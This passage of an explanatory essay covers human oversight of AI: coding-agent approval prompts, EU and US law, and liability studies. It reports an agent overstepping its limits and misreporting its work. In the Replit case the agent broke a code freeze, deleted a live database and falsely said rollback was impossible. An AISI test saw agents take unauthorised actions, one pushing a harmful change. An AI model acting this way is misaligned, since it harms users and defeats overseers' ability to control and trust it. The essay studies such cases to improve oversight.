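| 2 | Collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety or control, which a person checks and carries out | In the loop |
| 3 | Operation | Makes and carries out such decisions under human oversight | On the loop |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | Operates and adapts without relying on human oversight | None |

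The orange zone corresponds to Level 2 on the NRC's scale and ends at Level 3, much as it ends at Liu and Liu's delegation boundary in medicine. By analogy, Google's cooling system moved from Level 2 to Level 3. The scale also reflects the stakes, so Level 1 can include automated office work, where a mistake would not affect the plant's safety.

The NRC distinguishes autonomy from automation. A reactor protection system is automation because, like a grid's protective relays, it acts when measurements cross fixed limits. In an autonomous system, training on data determines when the system acts and what it does. A reactor can therefore shut down without human approval and still be at Level 0. This is reasonable because engineers can examine a fixed rule before anyone relies on it, while a trained model's behaviour is harder to predict.

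The levels are illustrative, and the NRC expects that higher ones may need closer scrutiny. An assessment published in October 2024 covered the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. According to the NRC, the existing framework was generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists eight types of possible gap, including "implied manual actions". For example, if a rule assumes that a person will close a valve, it may be unclear what a company must prove before an AI can do it. The agency's working group preferred to issue guidance in phases, and new regulations were among its least favoured options.

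Bye expects ordinary nuclear plants to keep some form of human oversight, though he thinks a fully autonomous reactor might be acceptable somewhere remote, such as the moon. He doubts that people can be relied on to step in after long periods of only watching. He also suggests a "wild idea" for keeping operators alert, in which a language model gives them good and bad advice in random order. An operator in a working plant might follow the bad advice, but the exercise would be harmless in a simulator, where it would also measure how often operators catch the AI's mistakes.

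## Software agents: asking a person before an action that cannot be undone

A software agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as a command line, a database or an email account, to carry out a task. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes or needs to ask a person something. An agent can delete a database as easily as read one, but engineers can copy the database beforehand, which they cannot do with a patient or a town's drinking water. Many of an agent's errors can therefore be undone if someone has prepared for them.

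### How an approval prompt works

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a website is slow. The agent reads the logs, identifies an old database table as the cause and proposes a command to delete it. The program that runs the agent pauses, shows her the command and waits for her to allow or refuse it. Until she allows it, the command is only a recommendation. If she refuses, the agent looks for another fix.

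At launch, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could read files freely but had to ask permission before it changed anything or ran most commands. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. A sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, limits the files Codex can change and the websites it can reach. When Codex needs to go outside the sandbox, the user can approve that one action or all actions of that type for the session. If she approves them all, she is only on the loop for later actions of that type.

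### Which actions need a prompt

Asking about every step would make an agent nearly useless, so developers sort actions by how much harm they could do. The table gives typical examples.

| Action | Can people undo it? | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | There is nothing to undo | Run without asking |
| Edit a file that has a saved earlier version | Yes, by restoring that version | Run, then review |
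| Delete a live database | Only from a backup | Ask first |
| Send money | Sometimes, if the recipient or bank cooperates | Ask first |
| Publish private data | No, once someone has copied it | Ask first or forbid |

The first two rows match the rules in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, under which the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Shell commands and anything that reaches outside the project get more scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also grades harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

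A rule for sorting commands into rows has to account for where a command will take effect and what could be lost there, because the wording alone doesn't determine the row. Uploading code to a team's private store is routine, but the same upload to a public site may be a leak.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8 percent of nearly a million sampled agent actions appeared to be irreversible. Sending an email to a customer is one example. Claude classified the actions itself, often without seeing the wider system, so the figure is rough. If the figure is roughly right, an agent that asked a person only before irreversible actions would interrupt people about once every 125 actions.

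### Making an action reversible

Engineers can reduce the need for approval by changing what happens after a mistake. With a backup, the average loss from a wrong deletion is roughly

R + q × L

where R is the cost of restoring the data and redoing any work since the last backup, q is the chance that the restoration fails, and L is the loss if the data is gone for good.

Suppose L is 100,000 and R is 500. A wrong deletion costs 1,500 on average if the company has tested its backups and they fail 1 percent of the time. It costs 20,500 if nobody has tested them and they fail 20 percent of the time. In the earlier cost calculation, the attentive reviewer saved 1,000 per case when the loss was irreversible. The same reviewer would save 205 with the untested backup and 15 with the tested one. A review costs at least 20, so it isn't worth doing once the backup is reliable. The agent must not be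 able to delete the backup too, or q, the backup's failure rate, could be close to 100 percent.

Drafts leave the last step to a person. For example, an agent can write an email to a customer and save it for someone to send. Delayed execution is a weaker safeguard. Someone can cancel a payment held until the next morning, but the money still goes out if nobody checks the queue. Keeping deleted files for 30 days gives people more time, so the files are still there even if the person who would notice first is away for a week.

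Restricting an agent's permissions can remove some dangers. *How we contain Claude across products* describes a setting in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, that lets it read and write files but not delete them. The agent could still overwrite a contract with nonsense, which can be as bad as deleting it unless the computer keeps earlier versions.

Database backups also miss much of what an agent changes, such as installed programs and settings. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, released two tools, StateFork and Waypoint, that branch and restore an agent's whole working environment. An agent can try a repair in one branch, and the user can return to the earlier state if the repair goes wrong. The tools can reverse only changes inside that environment, so they cannot recall a sent email.

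### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-English requests. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing in Replit stopped the agent from breaking it. The app also used a single database for testing and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty.

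The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." As The Stack pointed out, Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback reverts database changes.

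The deletion was reversible, but Lemkin could easily have treated it as permanent. SaaStr writes that the agent's false statement about the backups nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin had some reason to doubt the agent, because he had already complained that it was covering up bugs with made-up data and reports. But he badly needed a correct answer, and the agent's was the first he got.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Fortune (2025) reports that he announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit now documents the two kinds of database separately. Separating them is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it protects live data even if the agent ignores an instruction and the user isn't watching. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

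An approval prompt might also have saved the database, but only if Lemkin had recognised the command as destructive. Replit markets its service to people who cannot program. Anthropic similarly says that the typical Cowork user cannot be expected to judge a line of shell code, and it relies there on fixed boundaries rather than on the user's judgement of each command.

### How often people approve

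Developers can usually read the commands, but they see a great many of them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The company noticed this within weeks of launching Claude Code.

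Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. Users seem to skip approvals more often as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 percent.

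Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns rather than 5 percent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they supervise differently, by watching the work and stepping in when it goes off course. That can be sensible for file edits, but interrupting the agent is too late once it has deleted a database.

OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe 10,000 Codex actions, of which 720 would have interrupted a user for approval. They warn that so many interruptions lead people to turn off the limits, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand.

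Both companies responded by giving most approvals to a second AI model. In OpenAI's example, this checker approved 713 of the 720 actions and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. A person who sees three requests instead of 720 can spend 240 times as long on each. But the 713 actions the checker approved took effect without a person's approval, which breaks the orange rule if any of them could have done irreversible harm.

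Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Its checker blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and after repeated blocks, the ordinary prompts return. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say their checker does not guarantee security either.

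### What a 97 percent approval rate can hide

A high approval rate alone does not show whether the agent proposes mostly good actions or people have stopped reading the requests. In this invented example, two reviewers each see 1,000 commands, 30 of them dangerous.

| | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who refuses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Commands refused | 30 | 30 |
| Dangerous commands refused | 30 | about 1 |
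| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The most important measure of human approval is the catch rate, the share of dangerous commands that people refuse. The most direct way to measure it is to plant commands known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. Their catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The AI checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

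The testers also added little to the checker. The checker missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, about one in 20. A company that used both checks would have caught 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, but would have kept all the interruptions.

These results count against routine prompts, but they probably understate how well a careful engineer would do, because the testers had none of their own data at risk in the test environment. Anthropic also benefits when its agents run longer without interruption, although a test with planted commands is much better evidence than the approval rate.

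Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user authorised, the checker missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. When it missed one, it usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

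When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time, which suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with a stream of small ones. Some of those rejections surely reflect a preference for another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous plans.

### Evidence from outside the agent

A reviewer who sees only the agent's own account of an action has little to check it against. If the agent has mistaken the live database for a test copy, it may describe the deletion as "removing old test data", which will sound fine. Citations that appeared to support a wrong answer misled doctors in a similar way.

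Anthropic designed its AI checker to receive the user's requests and the agent's exact commands, but none of the agent's explanations. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its earlier commands, the checker did worse at spotting overeager actions. But without them, if the user asks the agent to "cancel my job" and the agent picks one from a list, the checker can't determine whether the agent picked the right one.

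A human reviewer needs to see the command along with facts that do not come from the agent. Before a deletion, the approval request could show the database's name, the number of records and the time of the last successful backup, all read directly from the database system. If Replit itself had shown Lemkin a list of saved versions, he would not have needed to ask the agent whether recovery was possible.

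Code review already gives people some of this evidence. In many open-source projects, anyone can propose a change, but it has no effect until a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, accepts it. The maintainer can read the code and test it on an isolated computer without relying on the author's description.

Human review protected a public open-source project in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 10 of 122 test runs, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to the project and tried to get it approved, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

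The refusal shows that a person can stop a harmful change even when the agent is pushing for it, but not how often reviewers would do so. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". AISI is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring that can block such actions before they reach a maintainer.

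## What European and US law requires of the human

Hospitals, utilities and software companies chose to adopt most of the human checks described so far. Legislators now require some of them, but "human oversight" can mean three different legal requirements.

| Demand | Example | When the person acts |
|---|---|---|
| A person can oversee the system | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | While the system runs, and perhaps never in a given case |
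| A person decides each case | California's rule on insurance denials | Before the decision takes effect |
| An affected person can obtain human review | Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR | Afterwards, if the person asks |

Only the second demand matches the orange rule. The first lets software act alone as long as someone can step in. The third helps when a decision is reversible, such as a refused loan, but is much less use to a patient whose tumour has spread while she waited for an insurer to reconsider.

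### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, and Article 14 sets out the requirement for human oversight. The first major amendments to the Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change this article, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Those requirements include accuracy and data quality, so a provider cannot use a human check to excuse an inaccurate system.

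Paragraph 3 requires measures that fit the risk, the setting and the system's level of autonomy. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. For example, a maker of screening software could block the "clear" button until a radiologist has opened the image, or tell hospitals to have a second radiologist check certain scans.

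Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The clause on automation bias requires the provider only to help people stay aware of the bias, which is easier than helping them resist it. Training did not stop wrong advice from misleading the physicians in the Pakistani trial. The power to "reverse" an output is also limited in the orange zone, where some outputs cannot be reversed once they take effect.

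Paragraph 5, the strictest, covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason given in the Act's recitals, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that a wrong match has serious consequences.

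A second check helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each independently catches half of the false matches, a quarter get past both. If both are swayed by the same high similarity score, almost half could get through. The word "separately" therefore matters, although the article does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's conclusion.

EU or national law can drop the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. This is a large exception because police and border agencies are the most obvious users of such systems. Even then, when police search recorded footage for a suspect, they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

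Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gives the job to a junior clerk who cannot overrule the software would break this rule, even if the software met Article 14.

### What Article 14 does not require

Outside the two-person check, Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each output, so a human on the loop can satisfy it. Some high-risk systems could not work if every output needed approval. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that triggers a safe stop when a dangerous condition occurs. Like a protective relay on the grid, it would be useless if it had to wait for a person to approve the action.

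The article also sets no minimum catch rate, no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases one person may oversee. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button works, but not that a tired operator would press it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address. With planted errors, like the dangerous commands that Anthropic slipped into its approval prompts, inspectors could measure how often operators catch mistakes.

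The Act lists the abilities overseers need and gives national authorities the power to enforce it. Victoria McClune (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem in *AI’s human in the loop means you* when she complains that nobody specifies exactly how to provide this oversight or how to enforce it. But she is right that a company could follow the text closely and still not know whether its overseers catch errors.

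People affected by a decision gain little from Article 14 itself. Under Article 26, deployers must tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in some decisions. Neither article entitles people to have a human decide their case again.

### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

A system can become high-risk in two ways.

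| | Listed uses (Annex III) | Regulated products (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Hiring, credit scoring, safety components in water or electricity supply | Medical devices, lifts |
| Test | The intended purpose matches a listed use and no exemption applies | The AI is the product or a safety component of it, and the law requires an outside assessment of the product |
| Duties apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

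The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Vara changed its AI models more than once during the PRAIM study, so a product like Vara's might not stay exempt for long.

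In critical infrastructure, the European Commission's draft limits the high-risk label to AI that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It excludes tools that only inform staff or improve efficiency. For example, software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but software that only analyses traffic flow is not. The label also applies only if a member state has formally identified the operator as critical.

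Suppose a water company buys AI that adjusts the dose of lye to save chemicals. Its purpose is efficiency, which suggests it is not high-risk. But a malfunction could burn customers, and according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amended definition of a safety component still covers systems whose failure endangers health. It is hard to tell which reading would prevail. Even if the software counts as a safety component, it could be high-risk in a large city but not in a small town whose waterworks the government has not listed.

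Medical devices follow the second route. AI in a medical device is high-risk only if the device also needs an outside assessment. Under EU device law, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs one, so AI that reads mammograms will normally be high-risk. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices, points out that the July amendments removed machinery from the group of products to which the Act's requirements apply directly, but kept medical devices in it.

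The requirements may change again if a European Commission proposal from December 2025 passes. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), it would make device law the main framework for medical AI. What overseers must do could then depend more on how the device rules incorporate Article 14 than on the article itself.

### Adding a human does not lower the risk class

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, a company cannot avoid the high-risk duties for the listed uses by having an employee approve every output. The Commission reasons that a system's class depends on its purpose, which a human check does not change. Human oversight is itself one of the duties for high-risk systems, so it cannot exempt a system from them.

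Systems that do minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for an assessment, can be exempt. In the draft's examples, software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders could qualify, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" could not. Giving an official the relevant legal provisions counts as preparation, but recommending an outcome in a specific case does not, because the draft treats such a recommendation as playing a decisive role.

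Typical orange-zone software, which makes a recommendation about a particular person, therefore stays high-risk if its purpose is on the list. The experiments with wrong AI advice support this approach, since people who had the final say often followed that advice.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission acknowledges. The final version was due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

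### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers far more than AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
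- EU or national law authorises it and includes safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

In the first and third situations, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data. A European screening programme that let AI clear women without a radiologist might need the women's explicit consent or a specific law, if a court found that an all-clear affects them significantly.

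The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could have someone click "approve" and call the decision human. European data protection authorities partly closed it in 2018 with guidelines that require meaningful oversight, not just a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Utah's draft definition of meaningful review follows the same idea in more detail.

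The Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the result to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to the score because the lender made the decision and SCHUFA only supplied a number.

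The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also reasoned that counting only the lender's step would leave a gap in protection, because the lender might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have no duty to do so.

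If people almost always adopt a system's recommendations, a court may treat those recommendations as the final decisions. A hospital or benefits office that relies on an outside company's scores should check how often its staff depart from them. A low rate proves little by itself, since the scores may be good, but staff who never depart from them would have trouble showing that they make the decisions themselves.

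The judgment did not ban credit scores. It left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception. It is less clear how the reasoning applies when a single organisation both produces the recommendation and acts on it, because then no legal gap arises from splitting the process between two companies.

Article 22 may still change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a wider package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appears to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In August 2026, the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation, as the law firm White & Case noted in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so the existing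 text and the SCHUFA judgment still applied.

### When the FDA leaves advice to doctors alone

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22, and the human's legal role varies by sector and state. In medicine, that role can decide whether the FDA regulates a piece of software at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

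- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline;
- it supports a health professional or gives them recommendations;
- it lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

Mammogram software and IDx-DR fail the first condition because they analyse images. A service that sends a prescription renewal straight to a pharmacy would probably fail the third, because no health professional receives the recommendation. A language model that reads a patient's notes and gives a doctor a suggested diagnosis and the reasons for it could meet all four.

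In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the conditions narrowly, so software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a set of options generally counted as a device. Under the guidance that replaced it in January 2026, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option, as long as only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency can withdraw this policy without a new law. Software for urgent decisions can still fall under the device rules, because a doctor may have no time to review its reasoning.

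The evidence that the change reduces safety is mixed at best. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when they saw a ranked list than when they saw a single brief answer, even though a list seems to leave the doctor more of the decision.

The fourth condition has a more serious weakness. It requires that doctors be able to check the software's reasoning, but the exemption makes sense only if they do check it and notice the errors. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians could check the AI's sources and still missed most of its errors.

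In the United States, software that advises doctors can fall outside device regulation if the doctor is able to review its advice, whereas under the European Commission's draft, having a human reviewer does not remove a listed use from the high-risk class. The American approach gets useful tools to doctors sooner, but it relies heavily on the doctor's review, which nobody is required to test.

### Insurance denials and the 1.2-second review

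American health insurers often refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. A wrong approval mostly costs money, but a wrong refusal can do irreversible harm if the patient cannot afford the treatment and goes without.

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX at the insurer Cigna. The software flagged claims in which the test or treatment did not match the diagnoses on Cigna's approved list, and a company doctor then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

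Cigna disputed the report. It described PXDX as simple sorting software that contains no AI and speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures. Although patients could still face a bill, Cigna pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not prevent anyone from receiving care.

Patients then sued in California, alleging that Cigna's doctors had not really reviewed their claims. In 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. At that stage, a judge asks whether the allegations would break the law if true, so the ruling does not establish that they are true.

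California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use AI or other software in their reviews, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may determine medical necessity, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

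SB 1120 sensibly guards more against wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals, letting software approve a request by itself but requiring a person for a refusal. Because the law covers algorithms and "other software tools" as well as AI, an insurer gains little by arguing that its system is not AI. But the law sets no minimum review time, so a regulator would have to show that a doctor who signed in seconds had not considered the patient's circumstances. Like other state insurance laws, it generally does not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, because federal law governs those plans.

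In January 2026, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to help review requests for certain procedures that Medicare considers prone to waste or misuse, such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and some knee operations. Emergency care is excluded. Software can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a request does not meet Medicare's rules.

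On paper, this satisfies the orange rule for refusals, but the clinicians who make the final decision work for companies that receive a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for the quality of the companies' work. A reviewer can have the information, time and authority to reject the AI's advice and still have a financial reason not to. Medicare's safeguards include audits, and doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. Critics fear that the incentives will cause delays and wrongful refusals, but the pilot has not yet shown whether they do.

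Appeals give patients the third kind of protection, but they may correct few errors on their own if few patients use them. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs allege that the insurer used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short older patients' nursing care. They say that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed their denials, and that more than 90 percent of the appealed denials were overturned. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. If the plaintiffs' figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90 percent figure is not the algorithm's error rate.

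### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known critique of such laws. He examined 41 policies, including Article 22, that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that a person be able to override the software, and others ask for meaningful human involvement.

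Green objects that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and the experiments with doctors largely support this. He also argues that the promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, since officials can reply to any complaint that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame then tends to fall on that person instead of the officials who bought the system.

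The second objection changes what review should be compared with. The earlier cost calculation compared it with letting the AI act alone, and found that an attentive reviewer saved 1,000 per case. But if the agency would never have bought the AI without the promise of review, the new system should be compared with the old process without AI. The reviewer in the example leaves half of the AI's errors in place, an average loss of 1,000 per case. If staff working without AI had caused an average loss of 600, the new system would be worse, even though adding review to the AI was worthwhile.

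Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and could reject it. Under his approach, Utah would have measured how often physicians catch planted errors in renewals before relying on their approval. These steps would delay adoption, and delay also does harm if the existing service is poor or, as with eye screening, many people never receive it.

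### Regulating the human and the machine together

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price propose instead that the law treat the person and the software as one system and regulate how well that system performs. Their reason is that adding a person to an algorithm can combine the weaknesses of both, or create new ones when the two have to hand work to each other. They think lawmakers often assume that it combines their strengths.

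The first step is for lawmakers to specify what the person is there to do. The article lists nine possible roles, including correcting errors, keeping things running when the software fails, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of those affected, slowing the process down and being accountable. The roles need different support. Someone who corrects errors needs independent information and time, while someone who explains a refusal to a patient needs to understand it and be able to talk to her.

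The Cigna case shows why this helps. If a doctor signs a denial to correct the software's mistakes, 1.2 seconds is too short for a review. If she signs because the law requires a doctor's name, the process may work as designed and still protect nobody. A rule that only requires "a physician" does not distinguish between these two purposes.

Crootof and her co-authors look to industries where regulation already covers people and machines together, such as railways, nuclear power and medical devices. The FDA, for instance, expects makers of some devices to test whether typical users can operate them safely. A similar test for AI advice would give clinicians realistic cases in which some recommendations are wrong, and measure the errors that remain in their decisions. The test would need repeating as the software and staff change, and a good result in a quiet test room may not carry over to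 a busy ward.

### In defence of oversight rules

Supporters can reply that neither criticism justifies removing the human. Catching even a small share of errors is useful when they are irreversible. In the earlier cost calculation, a review was justified if it caught about 6 percent of errors, and even Anthropic's testers caught more than twice that share of the planted commands.

Oversight also has benefits that a catch rate does not measure. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness under the AI Act by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, lists accountability as one argument for oversight, alongside reducing bias and error. A named overseer gives an injured patient someone to question, though who should pay is a separate matter. A person can also stop a system that is failing in an unfamiliar way.

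Green's criticism that human oversight gives false reassurance is strongest against laws that rely on oversight alone. It is weaker against the AI Act, which requires testing, risk management and record-keeping in addition to the human oversight in Article 14. The Act also addresses automation bias, though the clause is weak. Without an oversight rule, an agency might keep using its algorithm with nobody checking it, rather than give it up.

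This defence is a convincing case for keeping the rules, but it does not provide the evidence Green demands. European regulators have until December 2027 to decide what they will accept as proof of effective oversight for the listed uses, and until August 2028 for medical devices. The wording of Article 14 would allow them to ask for either a training certificate and a working override button, or the results of a test with planted errors.

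## Who answers when an approved recommendation is wrong

Even a careful reviewer misses some errors, and anyone harmed then needs someone to answer for it. Supporters of the orange rule see this as a reason to have a human decide even when that doesn't improve accuracy.

### The argument from responsibility

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes the intuition behind oversight laws: when a machine errs, a person should be there to correct it and absorb the responsibility, which gives people an incentive to put safety measures in place.

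The argument is strongest when the harm is irreversible. A patient left brain-damaged by the wrong drug cannot get her health back, so the law can offer her only an explanation, compensation and consequences for whoever was careless. Software cannot compensate her or lose a licence. A doctor who signed the order can explain it, a court can make the doctor or an insurer pay, and a licensing board can stop the doctor from practising. If nobody approved the order, the patient may have to sue the hospital, the software company and the company that supplied the underlying model, and each can blame the others.

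Knowing that she will have to answer for a mistake may also make the doctor check the scan again in time to prevent it. This matters most when nobody can repair the error.

The argument works only if the doctor could realistically have caught the error and fear of blame makes her more careful. But that fear could instead make her agree with the AI, because agreeing is easier to defend.

### How mock jurors judged a radiologist who overruled AI

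Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how blame falls when a doctor and an AI disagree. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist sued for missing something on a scan, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One group of 652 read about a missed brain bleed and another of 682 about a missed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, four of which involved AI. Nonalgorithmic gives these results for the brain bleed:

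| What the participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI had flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

The AI's flag raised support for the patient by about 17 percentage points. If each of the five groups had about 130 people, the data are compatible with an increase of 5 to 28 points. Telling people about the false alarms removed the increase. The remaining gap between 48.8 and 56.3 percent could be due to chance.

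Knowing the real error rates might help a radiologist even more. In the German screening study, about four in five of the safety-net alerts that radiologists accepted were still false alarms.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a second experiment, from March 2026, which varied what the radiologist did. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. AI flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible injury.

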